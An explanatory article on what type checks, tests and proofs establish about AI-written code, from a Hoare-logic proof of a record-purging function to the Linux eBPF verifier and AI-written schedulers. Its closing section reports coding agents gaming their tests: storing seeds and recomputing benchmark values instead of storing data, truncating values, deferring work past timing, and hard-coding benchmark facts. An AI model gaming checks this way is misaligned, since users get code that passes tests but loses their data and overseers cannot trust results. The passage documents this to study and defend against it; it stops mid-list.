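# Checking AI-generated code before it runs: what type checks, tests and proofs establish about safety goals

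## Well-formed code, specifications and safety goals

Checking software means comparing a program with something people have written down, such as the grammar of a programming language, a list of test cases, or a mathematical statement of what the program must do. Static checks examine the program's text without running it. Other checks run the program, usually in a sandbox, which is isolated so that the program cannot affect real systems. AI-generated code has made checking more pressing because there is so much of it and often nobody has read it closely. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, guesses that if AI has multiplied the world's software by ten, it has multiplied the software labelled "formally verified" by perhaps a thousand.

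The people who run these checks usually care about a safety goal, an informal aim such as not harming users or losing their data. A checking tool cannot use an informal aim, so it needs a specification, which is a precise, machine-checkable statement of what a program must do or must never do. A small example shows how much a specification can differ from the safety goal.

### A function that deletes old records

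A company that sells goods online keeps a record of every order, and its disk is filling up. An engineer asks an AI coding system for a function, `purge(days)`, that deletes old records, and adds the goal: "do not lose anything a customer may still need". The system returns this, in a Python-like language where dates are day numbers:

```
def purge(days: int) -> int:
    cutoff = today() - days
    deleted = 0
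    for r in list(records):
        if r.created < cutoff:
            records.remove(r)
            deleted = deleted + 1
    return deleted
```

A parser reads this text and works out its structure from the grammar of the language. If the AI system had left out a bracket, the parser would have rejected the function. A type checker then checks whether each operation receives the kind of value it can handle. It would reject the call `purge("ninety")`, because `days` must be a whole number, or a comparison between a date and a customer's name. Code that passes both checks is well-formed, meaning that it obeys the grammar and static rules of its language. Well-formed code can still do the wrong thing. If the `<` were changed to a `>`, the function would delete the recent records and keep the old ones, but it would still be well-formed.

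Tests catch that mistake. The engineer sets up a store with three records, 10, 90 and 400 days old, calls `purge(90)`, and confirms that only the 400-day-old record has gone. The reversed version fails this test, and the original passes. But a test checks only the cases it runs, and nobody tried `purge(-1)`, which sets the cutoff to tomorrow's date and deletes everything. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-written code, points out that if the developer and the model forget the same edge case, the tests pass and the code stays broken. As an improvement, it suggests property-based testing, in which a tool generates thousands of random inputs and checks whether some general property holds for each.

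That might not help here. If the property is "only records older than the given number of days are deleted", `purge(-1)` satisfies it and still deletes every record, because even a record made today is 0 days old, and 0 is greater than −1.

The remaining check is a proof. Keles distinguishes the "exists" claims of testing from the "forall" claims of formal verification. A failed test shows one bad input, while a proof covers every input, including those nobody thought of.

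### The postcondition and its proof

A proof needs an exact statement to prove. The usual form goes back to 1969, when the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, proposed a notation that programmers now write as {P} c {Q} and call a Hoare triple. Here c is a piece of code. P is the precondition, which must hold before c runs, and Q is the postcondition, which c guarantees afterwards. The triple means that if P is true when c starts, and c finishes, then Q is true at the end. For `purge`, write R for the set of records before the call and t for today's day number:

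```
{ days ≥ 0  and  records = R }
    purge(days)
{ records ⊆ R,  and every r that is in R but no longer
  in records satisfies  t − r.created > days }
```

The precondition excludes the call with −1 by requiring callers never to pass a negative number, so whoever writes the calling code must also prove that it meets this requirement.

Hoare's method supplies a rule for each kind of statement. To prove that an assertion holds after `x = f`, one shows that the same assertion with f in place of x holds before it. After the first line of `purge`, cutoff therefore equals t − days, because the substitution turns that claim into "t − days equals t − days". Loops need an invariant, an assertion that is true when the loop starts and that each pass preserves, so that it is still true on exit after any number of passes. For `purge` the invariant is "every record removed so far satisfies t − r.created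 > days". At the start the function has removed nothing, so the invariant holds. A pass removes r only if r.created < t − days, which rearranges to t − r.created > days, so the pass preserves the invariant. On exit the invariant is the second half of the postcondition. The first half holds because the loop never adds a record. A verifier such as Dafny, which checks code against its specification for every input the precondition allows, automates these checks.

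Hoare was careful about what such a triple leaves open. It describes the result "provided that the program successfully terminates", so a version of `purge` that loops forever satisfies it. So does a version that does nothing whatever, since the postcondition demands that *only* old records go and never that any of them do. Getting the disk space back takes another clause, that every record in R older than `days` has gone. (Writing specifications that accept exactly the behaviour their author wanted is hard enough to be a research subject of its own.)

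The rearrangement step adds `days` to both sides, so it also assumes that (t − days) + days equals t. Hoare's axioms describe the non-negative integers that a machine handles, and his axiom for this step applies only when the number subtracted is no larger than the number it is subtracted from. This condition matters if `purge` is compiled in a language that stores day numbers as unsigned 32-bit integers, which cannot be negative. If an engineer who wants to keep practically everything enters 30,000 on day 20,000, the subtraction wraps round to 4,294,957,296, and the function deletes every record because all of them are earlier than that. A proof in ordinary arithmetic would still have succeeded, but a proof from Hoare's axioms would have needed "days ≤ t" in the precondition.

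A proof's trusted computing base is everything it assumes in this way, including the compiler, the runtime, the model of the hardware and the checker. For `purge`, it also includes the server's clock and the database, which has to delete the record it receives and no other. Hoare already said that the reliability of a proved program depends on its compiler and hardware. Keles concludes that reviewers can skip the proofs but have to read the definitions and models and trust the provers.

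### A record under legal hold

Suppose the engineer has dealt with all of that. The precondition keeps `days` between 0 and t, and the proof is complete. A scheduled job then calls `purge(365)` and deletes, among other records, a fourteen-month-old order that the customer needs for a lawsuit over it. The company's lawyers had placed the order under a legal hold, an instruction to preserve anything relevant to a dispute, but they keep their list of holds in a separate system that `purge` doesn't read.

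None of the checks malfunctioned. The record really was older than 365 days, so the postcondition is true of this very run.

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for, has a vocabulary for such cases, much of it due to Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave. A requirement in their sense is a statement about the world that the system should help to make true. A specification is narrower and covers only what the machine can observe and control at its boundary with the world. In her account of the paper that she and Jackson published in 1997, Zave writes that for requirements the environment is "the only thing". Between the engineer's goal and the disk there are then four links:

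| Link | In the example | What examines it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal to requirement | "Do not lose anything a customer may still need" becomes "delete a record only if no customer has a use for it" | People's judgement |
| Requirement to specification | That becomes "delete only records older than `days`", with `days` set to 365 | An argument that rests on assumptions about customers |
| Specification to code | The text of `purge` | Tests, for a few inputs; a proof, for every input that the precondition allows |
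| Code to running program | The compiled function, the database, the clock | Tests, for the runs they make; a proof takes this link for granted |

The table leaves out the parser and the type checker because they check code against the rules of its language, and those rules are the same whether a function deletes records or plays chess.

Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, divides the same questions into verification and validation. Verification means checking whether the program, on its computer, satisfies the specification, and whether the specification satisfies the requirement if certain facts about the world hold. A machine could in principle do both checks if the statements were precise enough. Validation means checking whether people found all the relevant requirements and got the facts about the world right. Easterbrook considers validation inherently subjective because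 people can disagree about what is true of the world.

The hold slipped through between the requirement and the specification. van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, writes the argument that should connect them as an entailment:

{SPEC, ASM, DOM} ⊨ Req

If the machine meets its specifications, the assumptions about the world are satisfied, and the properties that hold there anyway (natural laws, for instance) do hold, then the requirement follows, so long as these statements are consistent with one another. Filled in for the nightly job:

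- Specification: if `purge(365)` deletes a record, the record is more than 365 days old.
- Assumption: if a record is more than 365 days old, no customer needs it.
- Requirement: if `purge(365)` deletes a record, no customer needs it.

The inference is valid, and a proof assistant, which checks written proofs step by step, would accept it immediately. But the assumption is false, and nobody had written it down. This is probably typical; Easterbrook remarks that people usually check this step by hand, if at all.

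Easterbrook gives a more serious example, taken from Jackson. An aircraft should enable reverse thrust only when it is moving on the runway. Software cannot sense a runway, but it can sense pulses from turning wheels, so the specification is "enable reverse thrust if and only if wheel pulses are on". This assumes that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer failed to detect the touchdown, the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and the aircraft overran the runway and caught fire. Two people died. Easterbrook counts the failure to detect the touchdown as one major factor among several. If he is right, testing the software against its specification would not have helped, however thorough the tests.

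The company can repair `purge`. The engineer adds an `on_hold` field to each record, makes the function skip any record where the field is set, and extends the specification and proof to match, which takes perhaps an hour. The assumption is now that the lawyers mark every hold in the order database before the nightly job runs. This is better than the old assumption because the company can ask someone to make it true. Van Lamsweerde calls such assumptions expectations and says that they may need dedicated procedures for people to follow. The proof still does not cover this assumption, however, and the repair does not help a customer who needs a fourteen-month-old receipt for a warranty claim. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, calls the fit between a specification and its purpose "entirely separate" from the program's adherence to the specification,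 and doubts that a programming language can do much about that fit.

### Rice's theorem

Even if we ignore the world outside the program, there is a limit to checking code against a specification. No tool can read any given program and always report correctly whether it deletes only old records.

The reason is a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. It concerns semantic properties, which depend on what a program does when it runs rather than on how its text looks. Halting on every input is a semantic property, but containing an if-statement is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that for any non-trivial semantic property, no program can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program has it.

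The proof reduces the question to the halting problem. Suppose a perfect checker for "deletes only old records" did exist. Take any program a and any input i, and write a new program T:

1. Run a on i, with no access to the records.
2. Delete every record.

If program a runs forever on input i, T never reaches its second step. It then deletes nothing, which satisfies the rule that it delete only old records, so the checker accepts it. If a halts on i, T deletes every record, including new ones, and the checker rejects it. The checker's verdict on T therefore shows whether a halts on i, for every a and every i. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide halting in general, so the perfect checker cannot exist. This argument requires the checker only to read T, not to run it.

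This argument depends little on records. For another property, the second step can be replaced with any program that differs from a never-halting program in whether it has that property. Such a program always exists because the property is non-trivial.

A checker that always gives an answer must therefore get some programs wrong, either by rejecting good ones or by accepting bad ones. A sound checker never accepts a program that lacks the property it checks for, but it rejects some programs that have it. If `purge` contained a branch that deleted today's records whenever n × n + n was odd, the branch would never run, because that number is always even. The function would be harmless, but a sound checker that couldn't work out that the number is always even would have to reject it. Type checkers also reject some good programs, whereas tests accept some bad ones.

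Cuoq (2013), in *Of compiler warnings discussions*, argues that sound analysers of ordinary C code are possible despite the impossibility results, which concern Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory. Cuoq adds that nobody needs to analyse arbitrary programs and that a couple of false alarms do not make a tool unusable. Bertrand Meyer, writing in Communications of the ACM, thinks false alarms can be almost as bad in practice as missed violations. He also says that real tools often leave out the harder features of a language, at least at first. He borrows the term "soundiness" to describe soundness outside the cases that a tool cannot yet handle. Anyone relying on a sound checker would benefit from knowing which cases those are.

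### Checking a proof by its form

Rice's theorem still allows a checker to require that each program come with a proof that it has the desired property. The checker then only has to decide whether the given text is a valid proof about the given program, which a machine can always do. A formal proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, and a machine can check both by matching patterns. Hoare observes that he can describe his assignment axiom "in purely syntactic terms", so it is easy to see whether a given line is an instance of it. Although the check examines only form, it establishes something about behaviour, because each rule leads only from true statements to true ones. This does not contradict Rice's theorem, because the checker still rejects good programs that arrive without a proof.

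Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, turned this into a working mechanism for operating systems, which they called proof-carrying code. It lets an application run its own code inside the kernel, the privileged core of the system, where a stray memory access can crash the machine. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and the code's producer attaches a proof that the code obeys it. The kernel then computes from the code the logical formula that must be true for the policy to hold, and checks that the attached proof proves that formula. Because the kernel computes the formula, the producer cannot substitute a proof of something easier. Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network packets an application receives. Each proof took between 1 and 3 milliseconds to check and had to be checked only once, after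 which the filter ran with no further checks.

According to Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*, the host has to trust only the safety policy and the implementation of a simple checking algorithm, whose core rules fit in a couple of pages of code. If somebody alters the code or the proof in transit, either validation fails or the altered code also obeys the policy. Necula contrasts this with cryptographic signatures, which identify who produced the code, but even trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act in bad faith. The same contrast applies to code from an AI system, since the host doesn't have to judge the system's competence or motives.

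Finding the proofs was difficult. In 1997 Necula thought that proving programs this way was unlikely to scale to programs of realistic size, and hoped that compilers would one day produce the proofs as they translated the code. AI has since made proofs easier to produce. Keles reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a billion lines for the proof assistant Rocq in a single verification project.

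A valid proof establishes only the stated property, under the stated assumptions. The policy for the packet filters mostly restricted which memory a filter could access, so a filter could satisfy it while discarding every packet its user wanted. Keles therefore wants people to say "formally verifying X properties of Y" instead of "formally verified software", and to list what the proof relies on. For `purge`, the label would be "proved to delete only records older than `days`, for `days` between 0 and today's day number, assuming that the compiler, the database and the clock work". This is clumsy, but a lawyer who read it might well have asked about legal holds.

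### Safety properties

The word "safety" in this literature can mislead. Computer scientists use "safety property" as a technical term, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, give the standard definition. They treat an execution σ of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as a set of executions. A program has the property if all of its executions belong to the set. P is a safety property if, for every execution σ,

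σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ and β is any continuation. In words, whenever an execution violates P, there is a point by which the violation has happened and after which nothing can undo it. Informally, some "bad thing" never happens. A Hoare triple is one of their examples, the bad thing being that the program starts in a state satisfying the precondition and finishes in one that violates the postcondition. Termination is a liveness property, which demands that something good eventually happens, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. That `purge` deletes only old records is a safety property. That it eventually frees the disk space is a liveness property.

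Under the definition, the "bad thing" that a safety property rules out must occur at an identifiable point if it occurs, but it need not be bad for anyone. For example, "`purge` never deletes a record older than a year" is a safety property, but enforcing it would fill the disk with the records the engineer wanted to delete.

The safety goal itself can be written in the form of a safety property. "No customer ever needs a record that `purge` has deleted" fails at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the failure. But the states it describes include customers, lawsuits and warranty claims, some of them years away, whereas the states of `purge` contain records, dates and a counter. A specification, as Easterbrook explains, can refer only to what the machine and the world share. So before anyone can prove anything, somebody has to choose an event inside the program to stand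 in for the harm outside it. Here the engineer chose the deletion of a record no older than `days`, which did not cover the order under legal hold because that order was fourteen months old.

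## Type checking and the Linux kernel's bytecode verifier

The postcondition for `purge` applied only to that function. Most code has no specification of its own and has to pass only the checks that come with its programming language or operating system. Type checkers and the verifier that decides whether a program may run inside the Linux kernel are checks of this kind, and they apply the same standard to every program.

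### How types exclude errors

A type describes the kind of value an expression produces, such as a number, a string (a piece of text) or a list of dates. The programmer declares some types and the checker derives the others by rules. One rule is that if `f` takes a string and returns a number, and `e` is a string, then `f(e)` is a number. Because the rule holds for every string, checking the code once covers every possible run. If no rule fits an expression, the checker rejects the program. A sound type checker therefore excludes all errors of certain kinds, such as calling a number as if it were a function, or reading a field that a record doesn't have.

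It does not exclude the reversed comparison in `purge`, which leaves every type as it was.

### Generating only well-typed code

A language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it draws one. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) added a check to this step. Their system checks whether the program could still be completed into a well-typed one after adding the drawn token. If it couldn't, the system sets that token's probability to zero and draws again. Every accepted token therefore leaves a program that can be completed into a well-typed one, so if generation finishes, the result is well-typed.

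An ordinary type checker works only on complete programs, so Mündler and colleagues had to build a new one. In one of their examples, a model is writing a function in TypeScript (JavaScript with types) and has produced `parseInt(num` so far. `parseInt` needs a string, but `num` is a number. Without the new checker, CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which is syntactically valid but leaves a type error. The new checker searches for a chain of operations that turns a number into a string. Numbers have a `toString` method that returns a string, so the checker allows `.toString()`, which the model used to complete the program correctly.

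The experiment used six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters: three sizes of Gemma 2, plus DeepSeek Coder, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5. It ran them on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises that come with tests. Without the constraint, 94% of the compile errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. The constraint reduced compile errors by 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP when the models wrote new code or translated code from Python. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by 3.5% for new code and 5% for translations. These are relative increases, so the gains in percentage points were smaller.

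The figures for Qwen2.5 32B show why. It wrote 636 programs for HumanEval, four for each exercise. About 130 failed, but only 17 of those had not compiled. The constraint got 15 of the 17 to compile, and about 14 of these then passed their tests. The other 113 or so failures were already well-typed, so the constraint could not fix them. When the task was to repair programs that had not compiled, the gain in correctness averaged 37%.

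Sometimes the type constraint only forces the model to write another statement, whether or not that statement is correct. DeepSeek Coder wrote a loop to find a number's largest divisor, with no return value in case the loop ended without finding one. The type checker required another statement, so the model added `return 1`, a sensible fallback. The checker would also have accepted `return 7`, because it has the same type.

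Mündler and colleagues' checker covers only part of TypeScript, so when measuring the gains they first let the model write freely and used the constraint only if the result didn't compile. The constraint therefore couldn't break a program that already worked, and their results don't show how often it would if it were always on. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same six models with the constraint on throughout, and unconstrained generation usually produced more correct programs. At the least random setting, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of HumanEval without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

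Much of the damage came from valid programs that the checker could not handle. In one exercise, Gemma 2 2B called `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript allows but the constraint does not. Under the constraint, the model could write `is` but not the rest of the name, so it completed the word as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests for "not a number". It then put the palindrome logic in a helper that nothing calls, so the program was well-typed but wrong. The constraint's checker rejected 982 of the 4,231 programs by this model that the real compiler accepted.

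All sound checkers reject some good programs, but a false rejection does more harm during generation than afterwards, because the model has to continue with less likely code. Biagiola and colleagues also tried TOML, a simple configuration file format, with a checker that accepted all valid TOML. In that test, the constraint improved correctness by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one.

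### Compiler feedback for Rust

Besides preventing mix-ups between numbers and strings, types can control which parts of a program may use a piece of memory and when, as they do in Rust, a systems programming language. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev et al., 2026) gives the example of a function that takes a reference to a message's header, deletes the header from the message, and then reads the reference, which no longer points to the header. Rust's compiler rejects the function because a value may not be changed while a reference to it is still in use. Copying the header first fixes the error.

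Stricter rules make valid code harder to write. Instead of blocking tokens, this later system fills the gaps in a half-written program with placeholders and runs the real Rust compiler on the result. If the compiler finds an error, the model sees the message and starts again. The method works with commercial models, which rarely expose their token probabilities. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 on two tasks, translating C libraries into Rust and using recently changed libraries, were:

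| | No feedback | Feedback on finished code | Feedback during writing as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation: failed to compile | 51.8% | 7.5% | 2.6% |
| Translation: passed the tests | 32.0% | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| Changed libraries: failed to compile | 51.7% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Changed libraries: passed the tests | 43.3% | 85.0% | 86.7% |

Compiler feedback helps a lot when half the programs don't compile, but little once nearly all of them do. In the last column, every program for the changed libraries compiled, but 13.3% still failed their tests. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) found something similar in competitive programming, where GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed mostly because of wrong answers and slow algorithms.

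### How the eBPF verifier works

Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel, for example to filter network traffic or monitor the system. A compiler turns a program's C or Rust source into eBPF bytecode, a list of simple instructions that work on eleven 64-bit registers. The kernel loads the program only if the eBPF verifier accepts it.

Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code is an earlier form of the idea. Its packet filters ran faster than those of the Berkeley Packet Filter, the older system eBPF is named after. Unlike proof-carrying code, an eBPF program comes without a proof, so the verifier has to derive the safety argument itself when the program is loaded.

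"Safe" here means meeting a fixed list of requirements, set out in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025). A program may access only the memory available to it and must treat the data there as the right type. It must release any locks and other resources it takes, stay within the kernel's small stack, avoid undefined operations such as division by zero, and terminate. According to Jia and colleagues, the aim in practice is to catch programming errors, not attacks, because the people who load these programs already have full control of the machine.

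*SafeBPF* (2024) describes two passes. The first searches the program's structure and rejects unreachable instructions, jumps to places outside the program and loops without a bound. The second simulates the program along each path it might take, and records what every register could contain. Suppose a table has 16 entries, numbered 0 to 15, and a program looks up a byte from a packet in it. In simplified notation, with the verifier's records on the right:

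```
      r1 = next byte of packet     r1 is in [0, 255]
      if r1 > 15 goto done         jump: [16, 255]; no jump: [0, 15]
      r2 = table[r1]               r1 is in [0, 15], so allowed
done: exit
```

The verifier follows both branches and accepts the program. If the programmer had written `r1 > 16`, execution could reach the third line with r1 equal to 16, and the verifier would reject the whole program, even if no packet ever contained that byte. A type checker would normally miss this mistake, because 15 and 16 are both numbers.

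A range is often too imprecise. If a program keeps only the even values up to 6, the range [0, 6] still includes 1, 3 and 5. The verifier therefore keeps five descriptions of each register (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026, *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*). Four are ranges, covering the full register and its lower half, each interpreted as a signed number (which can be negative) and as an unsigned one. The fifth is a pattern that marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown (x), so 01x0 stands for 4 and 6. The verifier uses each description to refine the others. For example, if the range is [2, 6] and the pattern is 01x0, it narrows the range to [4, 6].

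Following every path can take far too long. Each branch that could go either way may double the number of paths, so twenty in a row can give more than a million. The verifier therefore stops following a path when it reaches an instruction in a state that an earlier, successful visit already covers. *LPC's State Pruning* (2025), a set of slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, dates the first version of the verifier to 26 September 2014 and this shortcut to three days later.

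To guarantee that a program terminates, the verifier checks loops one iteration at a time and rejects the program if the total number of instructions checked exceeds a limit. *SafeBPF* gives program size limits of 4,096 instructions for ordinary users and one million for privileged users. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a termination check, because the check may reject programs that would have finished.

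### Good programs rejected, and flaws in the verifier

This caution makes extra work for programmers. Jia and colleagues searched the histories of three well-known eBPF projects and found 72 changes that developers had made to get safe programs past the verifier. The most common change, in 27 cases, was to split up or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. The developers of BMC, a system that speeds up the Memcached data store, had to write seven programs where two would have been enough in principle. In another 22 cases, developers had to get the compiler to produce bytecode that the verifier could analyze.

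Jia and colleagues looked only for such workarounds, so their count doesn't show how often a rejection is mistaken. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections from online questions, bug reports, fixes and the kernel's own tests. In 191 of them, the program had a bug. In the other 44 (19%), the source code was correct, and the compiler, the environment or the verifier caused the rejection. The rate in everyday programming could be quite different, since people rarely post questions about errors they understand.

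Some false rejections come from flaws in the verifier. Vishwanathan and colleagues describe a flaw that caused problems for more than three years. Suppose r1's bit pattern shows that it must be 15, but its recorded range is still [0, 15]. The program tests whether r1 is at most 10. The answer is always no, but an older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it also explored the "yes" branch and set the range there to [0, 10]. It then used the bit pattern to raise the lower bound to 15, which gave an impossible range from 15 to 10.

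That contradiction proves that the branch can never run. The verifier kept analyzing the branch anyway and eventually reset r1 to "any value", which could make it reject safe code. In one incident, Cilium, which manages networks for clusters of machines, could not load its valid programs after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster lost its connections.

Researchers had already used a framework named Agni to prove important parts of the verifier sound. They proved that if a program takes a branch with some value in a register, the verifier's description of that register on the branch still includes the value. This theorem holds trivially on a branch that no value can take, so it doesn't rule out contradictory descriptions there. It was also about accepting unsafe programs, whereas this flaw led the verifier to reject safe ones. Vishwanathan and colleagues designed a fast test for such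 contradictions. They verified its central operation with the proof assistant Lean and an SMT solver, and the kernel now includes that operation.

An error in the other direction would be worse, because a verifier that computed too narrow a range could accept a program that reads or overwrites the kernel's memory. Researchers look for such errors by fuzzing, which means running many generated programs and checking their actual behavior against the verifier's records. Anyone who relies on eBPF has to trust the verifier, which is much larger than Necula's proof checker. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), a survey, found that nobody had yet made a comprehensive formal study of the verifier's soundness, partly because the verifier has so many features and changes with every release.

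Jia and colleagues would drop the verifier. Their system, Rex, accepts kernel programs written in the safe part of Rust and leaves most of the checking to Rust's compiler. It is hard to establish from a program's code that it will terminate, so Rex uses a timer to stop programs that run too long. Without the verifier, programmers don't have to satisfy a second checker with different rules, but users have to trust the Rust compiler and its tools.

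AI models can repair some of the programs that the verifier rejects. Zheng and colleagues gave models 75 faulty programs, each with the verifier's log, and tested whether the verifier accepted the repairs and whether they behaved correctly. The verifier accepted 53 of the repairs by Qwen3.6 27B, but only 22 of those passed the remaining tests. It accepted 64 of the repairs by GLM 5.2, of which 28 passed. For both models, more than half of the accepted repairs failed the remaining tests.

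### Schedulers written by AI agents

Since version 6.12, Linux has also accepted eBPF programs as schedulers. A scheduler decides which waiting task runs next, on which processor and for how long. In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) first asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write a simple scheduler that runs tasks in order of arrival. One of three attempts succeeded. That attempt took 33 minutes and cost $6, and the scheduler it produced was slower than Linux's default for some workloads. The agent also needed full administrator rights and could have crashed the machine while testing.

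SchedCP is a layer of software between an agent and the kernel. The agent studies the workload, chooses or writes a scheduler, and submits it for checking. The first check is the eBPF verifier, which establishes that the scheduler accesses memory safely and that its code terminates.

A scheduler can satisfy both conditions and still work very badly. Suppose a scheduler puts every background task in a queue and never takes any out. Each time the kernel calls it, the code finishes promptly and touches only permitted memory, but the background tasks never run. "Every waiting task eventually runs" is a liveness property of the whole system over time, and the verifier checks only that each call to the scheduler ends. It also doesn't check fairness, meaning a reasonable division of processor time, or whether the machine does what the operator wants.

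SchedCP therefore adds further checks. A second static analysis checks for starvation (tasks that never get to run) and unfairness. The scheduler then runs in a small virtual machine, where tests measure its correctness and speed. If the scheduler passes, SchedCP issues a signed permit for a limited, monitored release and restores the previous scheduler if performance drops. The agent never gets administrator rights.

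SchedCP reportedly made compiling the Linux kernel 1.79 times as fast as under the default scheduler, though only by selecting and configuring schedulers that people had written. For batches of 39 short jobs and one long one, the agent wrote a new scheduler that starts the longest job first, and the average delay fell by a reported 20%. The verifier would also accept this policy on a desktop computer, where it could be maddening because a mouse click might have to wait for a video to finish converting. The evaluation is preliminary and includes no count of the faults that each check caught, so it is hard to know how much the search for starvation and unfairness contributes.

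*MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the operator's aim more directly. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues warn that a model told only to make one service respond faster may do so by starving everything else. Linux can remove a scheduler when it detects a stalled task, but a task that occasionally gets a little processor time does not count as stalled. MorphSched therefore accepts a scheduler only if it meets two targets in a trial run. The slowest 1% of the main service's requests must be faster than under the default scheduler by a set amount, and background work must keep a set share of its former throughput, 85% in one example.

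In a selection of test cases, MorphSched needed 69 attempts. Twelve failed to compile or to pass the verifier, 33 passed but missed the performance targets, and 24 met them. Most of the schedulers that the verifier accepted as safe to load were therefore not good enough to use, even by a standard that covered only two measurements.

Those measurements also have gaps. The background target covers only the program that runs beside the service in the trial, so a weekly backup, for example, would not count. Response times for the slowest requests improved in all 90 settings, but the average response time, which was not a target, got worse in 9 of them. The largest increase was 8.7%, for the Redis database running next to a memory-intensive program.

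## Tests in a sandbox: agents that passed without doing what was asked

MorphSched's trial run is a test, and people check most AI-written code with tests. Coding agents can also run tests while they work, read the failures and revise their code until everything passes. This strongly favors code that passes, whether or not it meets requirements the tests leave out.

### A database that stopped storing its data

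*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at UC Berkeley in which AI agents write whole databases from scratch, each for one workload. The databases are key-value stores, which keep a value (such as a customer's address) under a key (such as an order number) and return it on request.

Their system, Jitskit, starts from a description of the hardware, the expected workload and the required properties. One agent plans a design, a second writes the code, and a third reads the test results and suggests changes. The agents repeat this for up to 50 rounds, aiming for as many operations per second as possible. Each key-value store must pass correctness tests before Jitskit measures its speed. The central rule is that reading a key must return exactly the bytes last written under it. The published version checks all 250 million keys after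 loading them, and adds five tests of what survives a crash. Liu and colleagues chose key-value stores partly because they thought the central rule was too simple for an agent to get round.

In one early run, the agent made no progress for about twelve rounds, and then the store's speed rose roughly sixfold. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads values. The test data came from YCSB, a standard database benchmark, which computes each value from the key and a small seed. The agent had exploited this by storing a 16-byte seed for each key instead of the value, and recomputing the value whenever a test read it. The recomputed bytes were always right, so the correctness tests passed.

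The gain comes from the size of the benchmark's data. In Jitskit's main YCSB runs, 250 million values of 100 bytes come to 25 GB, which exceeds the memory budget of 8 or 16 GB, so a store that keeps the values has to fetch many of them from disk. The seeds come to only 4 GB, which is within either budget. But a customer's address can't be computed from an order number, so a shop that used this store would lose the addresses it saved.

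The agent hadn't broken any written requirement. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, a later paper from the same group, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) remark that few people would think to write down that a store must store what its clients give it, and add, "certainly we didn't!" They call this a requirement gap, a difference between what people want and what they have written down. They also find a model gap, a difference between the conditions the tests assume and those in real use, because real values, unlike those in the tests, are not predictable. Even if the requirement had been written down, tests with predictable values would still have passed the store.

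Liu and colleagues also gave the 18 specifications to Claude Code without Jitskit's other agents, and it cheated on at least four. For a workload of photo requests, it again stored only the beginning of each value and computed the rest. On other specifications, it truncated values to fit a fixed space or delayed part of the work until after the timing ended.

Jitskit now includes an auditor, an agent that reads the code every few rounds and writes new tests against any shortcuts it finds. In a run on data from Meta, the store used each key directly as a position in an array, which works only when the keys are closely packed whole numbers. The auditor's test scrambled the keys and ruled this out. The replacement also worked for other keys but was 17% slower.

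Formally verified code can still pass a test without doing what was asked. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) examines GenDB-V, a database engine that AI agents wrote and formally verified. Its developers report that it is 22 to 61 times as fast as two established engines, Umbra and DuckDB. On one machine, Umbra runs the benchmark's 22 queries in about 540 milliseconds, and just reading the data from memory takes about 280, so ordinary query processing could not be even twice as fast as Umbra. The agents had prepared special data structures for individual queries. In another mode, without those structures, they had hard-coded how the benchmark numbers its customers and orders. The code checks the hard-coded facts, so its answers may well be correct, but a company with different data should not expect the same speed.

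### What a test run covers

A passed test suite shows that the program behaved as expected on the inputs tried, in the environment where it ran. Occasionally, tests can try every input. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, which has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. A store of 100-byte values has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values for each key, far too many to test. Tests can also miss rare faults. One of Jitskit's designs returned a half-written value about once in 225 million reads. Jitskit's tests caught this fault, but an ordinary test suite very likely would have missed it.

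Agents usually run their tests in a sandbox, such as a container or a small virtual machine with strict limits on memory, network access and permissions. The sandbox adds containment. If an agent's version of `purge` deletes everything during a test, the company loses three made-up records. In return, the test covers only the conditions that somebody has put into the sandbox. Liu and colleagues examined their finished stores for anything that would prevent real use, and found faults that the tests, mostly 30-second runs of a single workload, had missed:

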